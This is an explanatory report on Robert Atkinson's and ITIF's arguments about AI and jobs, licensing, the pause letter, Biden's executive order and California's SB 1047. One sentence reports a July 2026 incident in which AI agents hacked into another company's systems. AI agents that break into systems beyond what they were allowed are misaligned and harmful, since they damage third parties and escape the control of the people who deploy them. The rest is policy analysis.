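# Robert D. Atkinson and ITIF on US Federal and State AI Legislation, 2023–2025

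## Who are Atkinson and ITIF, and what is their general case against restrictive AI rules?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a technology-policy think tank in Washington, DC. Robert D. Atkinson founded it in 2006 and was its president for twenty years. Between 2023 and 2025, as the White House, Congress and state legislatures considered whether and how to regulate advanced AI, Atkinson and his colleagues commented on many of their drafts. They generally wanted fewer restrictions on developers, faster AI adoption, and national rules in place of state ones.

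Atkinson has a doctorate in city and regional planning. He was a project director at the Congressional Office of Technology Assessment, ran an economic policy council in Rhode Island, and then became vice president of the Progressive Policy Institute, another Washington think tank. He is hard to place by party, as ITIF's biography page, *Robert D. Atkinson*, lists advisory appointments under every president from Clinton to Biden, including a seat on the G7's Global Partnership on AI during the first Trump administration.

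Daniel Castro succeeded Atkinson as ITIF's president on 4 May 2026, and Atkinson is now a senior fellow. Castro had been at ITIF since 2007, and in 2023–2025 he directed its Center for Data Innovation, which issues most of ITIF's statements on AI bills. Readers looking for Atkinson's own views therefore need to check the bylines. Castro wrote ITIF's *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* (2023), and he or Hodan Omaar, a colleague at the Center, signed most of the statements on particular measures. As president, Atkinson was responsible for ITIF's position, but the wording and detail of those statements were his colleagues' work. His own texts are mainly about jobs, productivity and China.

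A frontier model is a highly capable general-purpose AI model, and laws often identify such models by the amount of computing power used to train them. Under a licensing regime, a developer needs the government's permission before building or releasing certain models. Federal preemption means that federal law overrides state law. If Congress preempted state AI rules, for example, a California statute on AI developers would no longer be enforceable.

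### Who pays for ITIF

ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. They include Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, as well as drug makers, telecoms companies, Walmart, Boeing, a few family foundations and one anonymous donor. The page doesn't give amounts. Because it covers only the latest fiscal year, it doesn't establish who funded ITIF in 2023–2025.

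A critic would infer a conflict of interest, since several of these companies build frontier models or sell the chips for them, and ITIF argues against rules that would bind them. ITIF says it is independent and nonpartisan. Its World Economic Forum profile, *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation*, cites an internal code of ethics that includes "independence from external direction or bias", but outsiders have no way to audit that promise.

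Two facts count against the simplest version of the criticism. Atkinson was already attacking predictions of mass technological unemployment in a 2017 ITIF report with John Wu, years before ChatGPT. Some of his proposals, such as a higher federal unemployment tax on all employers, would also cost his donors money. Neither fact rules out a subtler influence, in which funders keep a think tank running because they like its existing views. The funding is a good reason to check ITIF's arguments closely, but it doesn't determine whether they are right.

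### The argument Atkinson took to the Senate

In 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues from both parties held listening sessions on AI called the "AI Insight Forum". Atkinson (2023) submitted a written statement to the 1 November session, which dealt with the workforce, and ITIF published a slightly longer version as his *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*. The day after the session, he answered the other speakers in ITIF's *Top 10 Things I Disagreed With*. Together these texts contain most of his general case.

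Atkinson begins by arguing that people have predicted mass unemployment with every new general-purpose technology. He quotes Calvin Coolidge's labour secretary on automatic machinery, President Kennedy on automation, and the AI scientist Nils Nilsson, who in the early 1980s urged leaders to "give up the notion of full employment". His modern example is a 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, which put 47 percent of US employment at risk. In an endnote, Atkinson compares the study's predictions with later employment. Insurance underwriters, whom he describes as the occupation at highest risk in the study, grew in number by 16.4 percent between 2013 and the end of 2021. Recreational therapists, supposedly the safest, lost 8.9 percent of their jobs. Across all occupations, higher predicted risk went with only slightly greater job loss.

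That is a fair criticism of Frey and Osborne, but whether it applies to later AI depends on how similar the technologies are. Atkinson claims that machine learning and large language models are "just software", better than earlier software but still unable to do most human work. ChatGPT can write a wedding toast, he says, but AI cannot look after people in a hospital, fight fires, repair plumbing, teach children, be a consultant or legislate. He expects companies to adopt the technology slowly, as they did with earlier ones, so that the number of people it displaces in any one year will be "modest at worst". In the *Top 10* reply he adds that electricity, steel and the internal combustion engine all brought faster change than AI has.

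The core economic argument is that new jobs replace those lost to machines. Assuming otherwise is what economists call the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. Atkinson gives the example of an insurance company that automates claims processing and cuts its staff by 10 percent. The dismissed workers may suffer, but millions of customers pay slightly lower premiums and spend the savings on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere. A few of these jobs are in new occupations, but most are in old ones such as personal training. The Federal Reserve also keeps the economy near full employment outside recessions. He points out that US productivity has risen about sevenfold since 1900, yet unemployment is no higher than it was then.

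Atkinson argues that competition would keep the insurer from pocketing the savings. He makes this argument most clearly in a later piece, where he writes that employers would love to pay ten cents an hour and charge outrageous prices, but don't because other firms would take their workers and customers. In the *Top 10* reply, he applies the same point to himself. If he could set wages, he would halve his analysts' pay and hire twice as many, but they would all leave for rival think tanks.

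Atkinson's evidence doesn't fully support his confidence. He writes that "virtually all scholarly studies" find no net loss of employment from productivity gains, but the summary he quotes comes from a 1994 OECD study. Of the two recent papers he cites, one supports his claim by associating AI-enabled automation in Europe with rising employment. The other finds that firms investing in AI want more educated workers, which doesn't establish what happens to the total number of jobs.

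Atkinson thinks that false fears about jobs "fuel opposition to AI progress", and he gives the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research as an example. He argues that Congress should do everything it can to speed up the development and adoption of AI, whether it assists workers or replaces them, because the country needs AI to raise wages and to compete with China. In ITIF's web version of the statement, he tells Congress to reject the advice to support only AI that complements workers. The copy on Schumer's Senate site lacks that passage, though Atkinson said much the same in public a day later. He wrote that if America had always followed such advice, it would still have elevator and telephone operators.

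Atkinson is not a libertarian, and much of the statement lists what government should do for displaced workers. In 2015 the United States ranked 33rd of 34 countries for spending on labour-market adjustment as a share of GDP, and Atkinson wanted that spending to rise. He also wanted states to let people train while drawing unemployment benefits, and schools to teach more statistics and computer science. He thought employers should consult workers when they bring in AI, and he admired Swedish unions, one of whose leaders told him they fear old technology rather than new.

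### Two default rules for new technology

The statement is about jobs and never mentions the precautionary principle. Atkinson's colleagues Castro and Michael McLaughlin instead set out the link between his economics and ITIF's view of regulation, in ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

They define the precautionary principle as the view that government should limit the use of any technology that may carry a risk of harm until its proponents prove it won't cause harm. Their alternative is the "innovation principle", which rests on the belief that the overwhelming majority of innovations benefit society and pose modest, reversible risks. Government should therefore let innovations go ahead, and regulate only where markets, courts and existing law seem unlikely to cope and the potential harm is more than minor. Even then, it should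 write rules that do the least damage to innovation and aim penalties at people who cause harm.

Castro and McLaughlin sort precautionary AI policies by severity. The most severe are outright bans, for instance on facial recognition by government. Others require approval in advance, which Castro and McLaughlin call "Mother may I?" regulation. Their main example is a 2017 proposal by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman for a National Algorithms Safety Board, which would license major algorithms before companies could deploy them. The mildest policies impose conditions that they consider unnecessary, such as human review of every significant automated decision. They would rather have regulators deal with AI sector by sector than create a single AI agency, and they would hold the operator who deploys a system responsible for its harms, not the developer who built it. ITIF made similar arguments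 four years later against licensing and state bills on frontier developers.

Near the start of their 2019 report, Castro and McLaughlin concede that the precautionary principle makes sense for some technologies, such as nuclear power, "because the risk of getting it wrong can be catastrophic". Both sides therefore accept that precaution is sometimes justified, but they disagree about whether advanced AI belongs with nuclear power or with the report's example of the Sony Walkman, which one New Jersey town banned pedestrians from using while crossing the street. Castro and McLaughlin offer very little on that question. They call Elon Musk's warnings about AI nonsense and quote two experts who agree with them, one of whom compares building a Skynet to accidentally building a space station out of Lego. That may have seemed like enough in 2019. But the innovation principle can't settle the question,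 because it rests on the assumption that the risks are modest and reversible. That assumption needs to be justified for AI, and the nearest thing to an argument for it in Atkinson's Senate statement is his description of AI as "just software".

### What he has added since

*Technology Fears and Scapegoats* (2024), which Atkinson wrote with David Moschella, disputes forty "myths" about technology. *Is Technology a Force for Good or Evil?*, a Bill Walton Show podcast episode with Atkinson and Moschella, mentions a range of these charges: privacy, misinformation, jobs, discrimination, inequality, harm to children and the survival of the human race. The host reports that they consider most of them "agenda driven bunk". The book applies the 2023 argument to many more complaints but keeps its structure, treating AI as the latest target of a long habit of blaming technology.

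Atkinson's October 2026 essay "Techno-Doom Panics Are Wired Into Our Brains" argues, according to ITIF's summary, that brains react to uncertainty with fear before people can reason about it, and that giving in to such panics is bad for humanity. The essay offers a psychological cause for a pattern he had earlier only documented. People may well be disposed to fear new things, but some new things are dangerous, so this explanation doesn't make the pattern better evidence about AI.

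The essay also treats fear of AI as groundless panic at a time when people were reacting to real events. A month earlier, Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, described a meeting in suburban New Jersey where voters questioned their congresswoman about machines that improve themselves. They had been reading about a July incident in which AI agents made by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems, and Anthropic had just reported that criminals and state-backed groups were using its models to design bombs and pathogens. Barrett thinks the apocalyptic talk of AI executives is a misdirection, but he found the voters' mood understandable.

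### How the forecasts have held up

Atkinson's claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, is the most open to challenge. One speaker at the forum thought AGI could arrive within five years. Atkinson replied only by quoting the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who compared such predictions to seeing better combustion engines and concluding that "warp drives are just around the corner". Brooks wrote that in 2015 about the AI of that time, and Atkinson gave no argument of his own about why language models would stall.

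The five years run until November 2028, so the speaker may still turn out to be wrong. But by late 2026 the models can do far more than "just software" was meant to suggest. They often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson (October 2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Atkinson (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?*, written for a Fall 2025 symposium, still saw no reason to expect AGI "anytime soon, if ever". He described AI as a great tool for analysing "discrete information sets", such as in drafting legal briefs, which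 underestimated it. His counterexample, that AI can't take care of toddlers in a daycare centre, has held up much better, as have the examples of plumbers and firefighters.

His point about slow adoption has also held up well. In December 2026, Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reported Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses used AI and that use at work was rising gradually.

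The evidence on jobs is mixed, but so far it supports Atkinson more than his opponents. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, finds no "AI jobs apocalypse" in the 2026 data, but it does find some evidence of weaker demand for young white-collar workers, at a time when unemployment among new graduates has reached 5.6 percent. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) puts employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs 19 percent below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed occupations, with no discernible drop in total headcount.

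In his 2023 statement, Atkinson cited a 2018 ITIF analysis in which low-wage, low-skill jobs had the highest risk of automation. The correlation between an occupation's average wage and its risk was -0.52. That pattern doesn't match the current situation, in which the young people having trouble are in white-collar work. But Atkinson had warned that the analysis came before large language models, which might have a greater effect on "some knowledge jobs".

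ITIF has given two rather different readings of the 2026 evidence on AI and jobs. Long (2026), in *New Evidence Contradicts Myth that AI Is Destroying Jobs*, argues that firms which adopt AI intensively hire more people, including at entry level. That may be so, but growing firms are likely to both adopt more AI and hire more people, and their extra staff may come at the expense of shrinking rivals. Then on 5 November an ITIF blog post stated that policymakers lack the data to know how AI is affecting employment. It seems right to judge Long's argument by that statement, which is also hard to reconcile with ITIF's unqualified certainty in 2023.

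Two years of labour data can't settle the bigger question of whether the lump-of-labour argument would still hold if AI became much more capable. The argument shows that automation frees up spending, which creates demand for work, but not that people will do that work. In the past they did, because machines could take over only some tasks. If AI could do most of the remaining tasks more cheaply, customers would still spend what they saved on insurance, but machines would supply much of what they bought. Atkinson replies that Americans would want more even with incomes of $600,000 a head. No doubt they would, but the worry here is whether people would be hired to meet that demand, not whether demand would run out.

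The economist Anton Korinek, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), says that if the quest for AGI succeeds, it is possible that "labor itself becomes optional for the economy". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks new jobs probably won't fully make up for the lost ones. Wang and Wong (2026) estimate the possible effects in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, a Richmond Fed working paper. In their model, AI learns from workers, raises productivity, and displaces the workers if the two sides can't renegotiate. Calibrated to US data, the model implies a threefold gain in productivity and a 23 percent loss of employment, half of it within five years. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and have not been observed. The model also has a long-run state in which unbounded AI increases employment. Still, it shows how productivity could rise sharply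 while employment falls, without relying on the lump-of-labour fallacy.

Professional opinion has also moved since Atkinson claimed it for his side. FEE's *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (2026), a commentary from a free-market foundation, describes and rejects a letter whose signatories range from Joseph Stiglitz and Paul Krugman to Tyler Cowen. The signatories think AI could bring "large-scale job displacement" along with big improvements in living standards, much faster than the Industrial Revolution did. Atkinson has also become a little more careful. In *Are We in the Middle of an AI Boom or Bubble* (2026), he grants that nobody can predict the future and suggests that AI could have some hiccups and then grow steadily. He hopes for productivity growth of 3 percent a year instead of about 1.5, "if we are really lucky". At 3 percent, output per hour doubles in about 23 years, which would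 be very good by recent standards but far from the world Korinek has in mind.

Much of the policy doesn't depend on Atkinson's forecasts. The case for helping displaced workers gets stronger if he is wrong about jobs. The objection to outlawing useful automation just to preserve existing jobs also mostly holds, although admitting that the affected workers may be hurt concedes much more if they can't find other work. Competition with China is a reason to care about AI on any forecast, but a more powerful technology is also more dangerous to rush, so it doesn't follow that faster is always better.

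The advice to accelerate everything, whether it complements workers or replaces them, and the advice to wait for harm before making rules both depend on the forecasts. They are sensible for a technology that spreads slowly and whose mistakes can be corrected afterwards. The case against licensing depends on the forecasts only in part. Castro and McLaughlin objected that advance approval is slow and costs startups more than it costs large firms, and that it is hard to say which systems are big enough to need it. Those would be real problems even if AGI arrived next year, but they might not be decisive, since they accepted precaution for nuclear power, where approval is also slow and expensive.

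## What did they say about pausing AI, licensing developers and the Biden executive order?

In March 2023, the signatories of an open letter asked "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Richards (2023), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, quotes their reason, which was that developers should build powerful AI only once people are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. This reasoning is very close to the precautionary principle, which Castro had been arguing against since 2019.

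Castro replied for the Center on 29 March. In *The Sky Is Not Falling*, he called the letter's comparison of language models to human cloning and eugenics "outrageous and unfounded" and said the letter's backers had no evidence that the models posed an unprecedented existential risk. He argued that a pause would let China gain an advantage, and that the real risk for most people was that AI would arrive too late to improve health care, address climate change and prevent accidents at work and on the road.

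The signatories wanted developers to show that the next models would be safe, while Castro wanted critics to show that they would be dangerous, and neither group could do so. His list of lost benefits also fits the letter poorly, because the signatories asked for a halt to training stronger systems, and hospitals and factories could have gone on adopting existing ones. His point about China is stronger, since the letter was addressed to all labs but nobody had a way to make Chinese labs comply. Even at home, only governments could have enforced a pause, as the computer scientist Andrew Ng objected in a round-up of critics by Fortune (2023), which called the Center "a reliably pro-Big Tech think tank".

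Atkinson himself seems to have mentioned the letter only in passing, in his Senate statement that November. On 1 May, Grady and Castro (2023) proposed in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* that policymakers "hit pause" on any new rules aimed at generative AI until the hysteria died down.

### The licensing proposals

Two weeks later, on 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the country needed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (quoted in Wheeler, 2023). He said the agency should also be able to revoke licences. Altman was vague about the threshold. The Washington Examiner (2023) reported that he suggested licensing products that could persuade or manipulate people's beliefs, which would have covered the image generator Midjourney as well as ChatGPT. Microsoft soon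 proposed something similar for "highly capable" models, according to Axios (2023).

The most developed version came in September from Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. Under the outline Blumenthal's office published, companies would need to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to give the body information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share enforcement power.

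The senators didn't define "sophisticated" or specify whether a company would need its licence before training a model or only before releasing it. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) took the stricter reading, in which only licensed companies could work on such models.

### ITIF's answer

On the day of Altman's hearing, Omaar called the plan for a national AI regulator that hands out licences "seriously flawed" in a statement for the Center for Data Innovation (2023). She argued that it would be a mistake to have one agency regulate all AI, just as it would be to have one regulate all human decision-making, because harm in consumer finance is judged by very different criteria from harm in health care. Castro tweeted much the same argument. Omaar added that the United States had never made internet companies get a licence before selling their services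 online. She wanted Congress to pass laws on privacy and algorithmic accountability, give existing regulators more technical expertise, and have agencies write AI strategies for their own sectors.

Web searches found no statement by Atkinson himself on licensing AI developers. He very probably opposed it, since he argued generally against slowing AI down, but the reasons given here come from his colleagues.

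Omaar was attacking a broader proposal than Altman's. She wrote about licences for "companies that make AI" and compared this to licensing every internet company, but Altman wanted to license only work above a threshold. Her point about sectors is a good argument against a single agency that supervises both credit scoring and medical software. It is much weaker against an agency for a few very capable general models, which don't belong to any sector until somebody uses them. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted to license both kinds of system, so her case was stronger against the facial-recognition half of their framework than against the GPT-4 half.

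Several senators had come to regret her internet precedent. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Senator Dick Durbin said at the hearing that government had been inclined to get out of the way of online platforms, and that he wasn't happy with the outcome. He mentioned child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales.

Castro had set out much of the reasoning three months before the hearing, in his *Ten Principles* for ITIF. The only licences he discusses there are occupational. He complains that medical boards and state bars consist of professionals who may not want to compete with AI, and that they can keep out AI services that perform as well as their own members. But two of his principles apply directly to developers. He thinks government should regulate performance instead of process. For example, it could make lenders validate that their credit models assess risk accurately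 for every protected group, without telling them what data to train on. He also wants rules for particular uses instead of rules for the technology, just as regulators set different kinds of safety standards for knives in hospitals and in kitchens. The Blumenthal–Hawley licence conditions were nearly all about process, and half of them would have applied to a technology regardless of its use.

Another of the ten principles, that rules should treat firms equally, is hard to reconcile with the complaint that licensing would crush startups. Castro rejects the usual remedy of exempting small firms and would instead lighten the burden for everyone. But he could have accepted a capability threshold without giving up the principle, because it would apply to models based on their power, not the size of the firm. A startup with a very powerful model would need a licence, while Microsoft wouldn't need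 one for a weak model.

In ITIF's *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (2024), Omaar and Castro sorted 28 concerns about AI by the type of response they thought each needed. Four needed AI-specific regulation: government surveillance, harmful decisions, fraud and identity theft, and safety failures. Six needed general laws, such as a national privacy law, and thirteen needed policies other than regulation, such as research funding or technical standards. They thought the remaining five, including mass unemployment and tech monopolies, needed no new policy. They did not recommend licensing developers for any of the 28.

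### How good are the objections to licensing?

People well outside ITIF also worried that licensing would hurt competition. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, told the Washington Examiner that startups might not have the time or cash for the legal process, and that licensing could be immensely limiting for open-source developers. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, had a similar concern. The commission oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves, and in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) he writes that they ended up protecting the businesses that held them. Those businesses, he argues, used their economic power to gain political power and got many of their public duties weakened or removed. He also expected "pirate AI", because anyone can download an open model and modify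 it.

Wheeler still wanted a new federal agency, with standards that would bind every developer, not just the few with licenses. Brookings discloses Google, Meta and Microsoft as donors, and all three also fund ITIF, Google through its parent, Alphabet. Evidently, a think tank's authors can disagree with ITIF about regulators even when the think tank has these donors.

Supporters of licensing can reply that a high threshold would spare nearly all startups. Gary Marcus, an NYU professor who testified beside Altman, noted that these models are expensive to train. A company that can afford the training can presumably afford to apply for a license. This argument is persuasive as long as dangerous capabilities stay expensive. If training gets cheaper, a fixed capability threshold would cover more small developers, and the competition problem would return.

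Licensing also requires approval before anyone has shown harm, and this is its most direct conflict with ITIF's innovation principle. According to an essay in Law & Liberty, licensing only projects that can be shown to be safe is a bureaucratic version of the precautionary principle, nobody can know a system's properties before it exists, and even ChatGPT's creators were surprised by what it could do. But that unpredictability seems at least as good a reason to test models before release. Blumenthal and Hawley also asked for less than proof of safety, since their conditions concerned a company's testing and reporting programmes. Senator Peter Welch compared AI to nuclear reactors, which nobody may build without a licence. Castro and a co-author had accepted precaution for nuclear power in 2019, so they would have to argue that the comparison is wrong.

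ITIF's best argument, I think it's fair to say on the evidence, is about testing.

Omaar and Castro wrote in 2024 that neither businesses nor regulators know how best to test the safety of AI systems, and a licence that depends on tests can't be more reliable than the tests. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn more generally in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that lawyers propose AI rules that may be technically impossible. As a remedy, Omaar and Castro proposed two national databases, one for AI incidents and one for vulnerabilities. These would help with faulty medical devices and car crashes, where regulators can learn from early cases, but would do little about a harm that is disastrous the first time it happens.

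The two authors proposed a more serious alternative for biological weapons. They argued that a chatbot that explains pathogens helps a user "step over a curb", in a phrase they quote, but that an attacker still needs laboratory skills and materials. They therefore wanted companies that rent out remote-controlled laboratories to check who their customers are and what they are making. This would regulate a use, as Castro's principles recommend, and it would also work against people who don't use AI. Supporters of licensing would probably want both controls. In an essay in Lawfare, they argue that many of the coming challenges stem from the most capable general models, and screening laboratories does nothing about cyberattacks. The curb comparison also described the chatbots of early 2024 and may not hold for more capable ones.

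Omaar was more open-minded about superintelligence than Castro had been in his reply to the pause letter. Omaar (2023) told a session of Schumer's forum on 6 December that some experts warn of AGI while others dismiss it, and that policymakers can't know which group is right and will have to contend with the possible risks. She proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life, in which companies would take part voluntarily. The institute would define AGI, devise tests for it, and plan whom to notify if somebody built it.

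Omaar compared the fear of AGI to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists could answer that fear with physics they understood well, but Omaar accepted that research on AI safety was "still nascent". An institute that raises the alarm once AGI exists is also of limited use if the danger begins at that moment. But a licensing agency would have needed tests for dangerous capabilities, so her proposal could have been a first step towards such an agency.

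Congress never adopted the framework, and the industry's enthusiasm faded. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he stressed that regulation mustn't slow American AI down, Fortune (2025) reported. The Center became slightly more open to regulation. Maldonado (2026), in *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, welcomed a House draft that included transparency requirements for the most powerful AI systems and audits by verifiers, who would be licensed instead of the developers. But rules that single out the most powerful systems regulate a technology, which Castro had told legislators in 2023 to avoid.

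### The Biden executive order

The strongest provision in President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was a duty to report, and the order created no licences. Dougall and Ostrowski (2024), in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*, explain that companies developing "dual-use foundation models" had to tell the government about their training activities, how they protected the models' weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities. The definition covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform very well at tasks posing security risks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. Biden based these duties on the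 Defense Production Act, a 1950s law that lets the White House require private companies to prioritise government orders.

Most of the technical work went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It had 270 days to produce guidelines for safe development and red-teaming, and it was to start work on benchmarks for evaluating AI, especially for cyber and biological risks. The order was mild on watermarking, meaning hidden or visible marks that identify AI-generated content. The Commerce Department would report on the available methods, and the White House budget office would then tell federal agencies how to label their own material.

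Omaar welcomed the order the same day. In ITIF's *Executive Order on AI Steers the United States in the Right Direction* (2023), she wrote that it "sets a clear course for the United States" and gave industry long-awaited guidance on red-teaming, watermarking and NIST's risk framework. She also liked its plans for AI in education, health care and government, but thought adoption at scale would take far more money. Her main warning was that red-teaming standards, screening of synthetic DNA orders and detection of AI-generated content were all open research problems, and that industry often hasn't adopted solutions because "those solutions don't yet exist". She wanted the government to keep funding the research.

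Omaar was right about watermarking, at least. In the Washington Examiner's *Biden executive order on artificial intelligence faces enforcement obstacles*, Paul Barrett of NYU's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, who wanted Congress to provide more resources for testing, also said that the tools for detecting AI-generated content weren't yet effective. It is more surprising that Omaar's statement doesn't mention the Defense Production Act or the reporting duty, the part of the order that companies couldn't ignore.

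Free-market groups objected to that part. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, complained of a broad expansion of government oversight in *President Biden's Executive Order on AI Reinforces His Administration's Hostility* (2023), and its sister foundation later sued. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told a House subcommittee in 2024 that Biden had turned a law meant to encourage production into one for curtailing innovation. He cited a letter from twenty state attorneys general who made the same objection, and said the order treated new AI services as "guilty until proven innocent".

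The legal objection was reasonable. Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University with no obvious stake, also thought the order might go beyond the act. "Guilty until proven innocent" is harder to defend, since a company that filed its reports didn't need anyone's permission to release a model. Thierer and ITIF agreed on much, including regulation by sector and a dislike of new AI agencies, but they differed over whether reporting to the government was the beginning of a permission system. Omaar evidently didn't think it was, and the Center later cited the order as a reason for California not to pass SB 1047.

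By May 2024, Omaar and Castro had a more specific complaint, about Biden's instruction that the Department of Homeland Security consult experts to assess whether AI could increase biological and other threats. They thought this would be difficult because hardly any benchmarks existed for the specialised biological design tools that worried them most, and they wanted Congress to have the evaluations built first.

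Atkinson's own opinion of the order is uncertain. According to a page on ITIF's site, the Washington Examiner quoted him as pleased with the White House's process but preferring to "have Congress weigh in". The stored copy of the Washington Examiner article attributes the same words to Robert "Steyer", executive vice president of policy at the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association with a similar name. The newspaper may have named Atkinson at first and changed the article later, or someone at ITIF may have confused the two organisations. The stored copy has no correction notice to settle the question, so the quotation isn't safe evidence of what Atkinson thought.

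Thierer had pointed out that another president could easily undo the order. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with other Biden policies, 78 in all. Three days later he signed a replacement that required agencies to review the work done under the old order, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told MeriTalk that Biden's order had supported responsible adoption and largely matched the priorities of Trump's own first term. No ITIF reaction to the revocation has surfaced, although Omaar had warmly praised the order fifteen months earlier.

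The law firm DLA Piper (2025) expected the states to fill the gap with a growing patchwork of laws, enforcement actions and lawsuits. California's attorney general had issued two legal advisories on AI a week before Trump took office.

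## Why did the Center oppose California's SB 1047, and how did it judge later state laws?

California State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, almost a year before Trump revoked Biden's order. He wanted the developers of the largest models to guard against disasters such as mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million of damage. On 20 February 2024, Omaar set out the Center's objections in ITIF's *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts*. She thought the bill would hamper AI development in the state where much of it happens and undermine better federal work. A web search did not find Atkinson's own view of the bill.

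### Omaar's objections to the original bill

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to models likely to perform about as well on standard benchmarks. It also applied to any model that fell below "the relevant threshold on a specific benchmark" but had "otherwise similar general capability". Omaar called this last test "largely unintelligible" because the bill defined none of its terms.

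She was right, because a developer couldn't have known whether the law applied to it, and repeated violations could cost up to 30 percent of what it had spent on developing the model, excluding labour. Wiener presumably wanted to stop developers from escaping the law by training an equally powerful model more efficiently. He had reworded the definition by April, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for a hearing that month, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), conceded that even the new version "suffers from a lack of clarity".

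Developers of these models had two options, the easier of which was to certify, before training and under penalty of perjury, that they could reasonably exclude the possibility of the model having a hazardous capability. Omaar objected that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Wiener's own defence of the compute threshold partly supports her when the capability is a specific task, such as helping someone build a weapon. He told the committee that average performance rises predictably with computing power, but that performance on any individual task is less predictable.

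But the bill didn't require developers to certify anything. As the Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out, they only had to determine whether they could, and most of them probably couldn't. They would then take the second option and adopt a list of precautions. Omaar described this structure correctly, unlike the trade associations that told the committee the bill put developers in "a perpetual catch-22" and made training impossible. If a model's abilities are as unpredictable as she argued, requiring precautions seems reasonable.

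Her warning about perjury was much weaker. She wrote that if other people misused a model in ways its developers hadn't foreseen, the bill's new Frontier Model Division "could seemingly hold them liable for a felony". Under the February text, the division couldn't prosecute anyone. It would have reviewed certifications, issued guidance and advised the attorney general, who could bring civil suits. Perjury in California also requires a person to state something they know is false, as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains, so an honest prediction that turned out wrong was not a crime. Wiener likewise told the startup accelerator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." Some critics worried that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause anyway, which is possible.

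The second option involved nine duties, which Omaar called "entirely impractical", though she discussed only two of them. Most of the others were fairly ordinary, such as protecting the model from theft, writing a safety protocol, putting senior staff in charge of it and reviewing it every year. Oddly, she didn't mention the ninth, even though it conflicted most with ITIF's principles. It barred developers from starting training while there was still an unreasonable risk that someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe.

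The two duties she did discuss were badly drafted. The bill required developers to implement "all covered guidance", which included any safety practice "commonly or generally recognized by relevant experts in academia or the nonprofit sector". Experts disagree, so no developer could have been sure of complying. Developers also had to be able to shut down the model, including all copies and derivatives, on every computer in the control "of a person", but the text doesn't specify which person. If it meant anyone, releasing an open model would have been illegal in practice, because a developer can't switch off copies that strangers have downloaded. Brookings maintains that earlier versions of the bill clearly limited this duty to models under the developer's control, but the February wording doesn't make that clear.

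Omaar also disliked the duties on data centres. A company that rented out enough computing power to train a covered model had to record who the customer was, how they paid and what they wanted it for, keep the records for seven years, and be able to shut everything down in an emergency. The duties covered only clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. Even at that speed, a run of 10^26 operations takes about twelve days. Omaar called the duties "a series of kill switches" but didn't explain why the burden would be too great. Later that year, she and Castro recommended a similar customer check for companies that rent out remote-controlled laboratories. The paperwork is about the same, though they could argue that a laboratory is much closer to the harm than a computer is.

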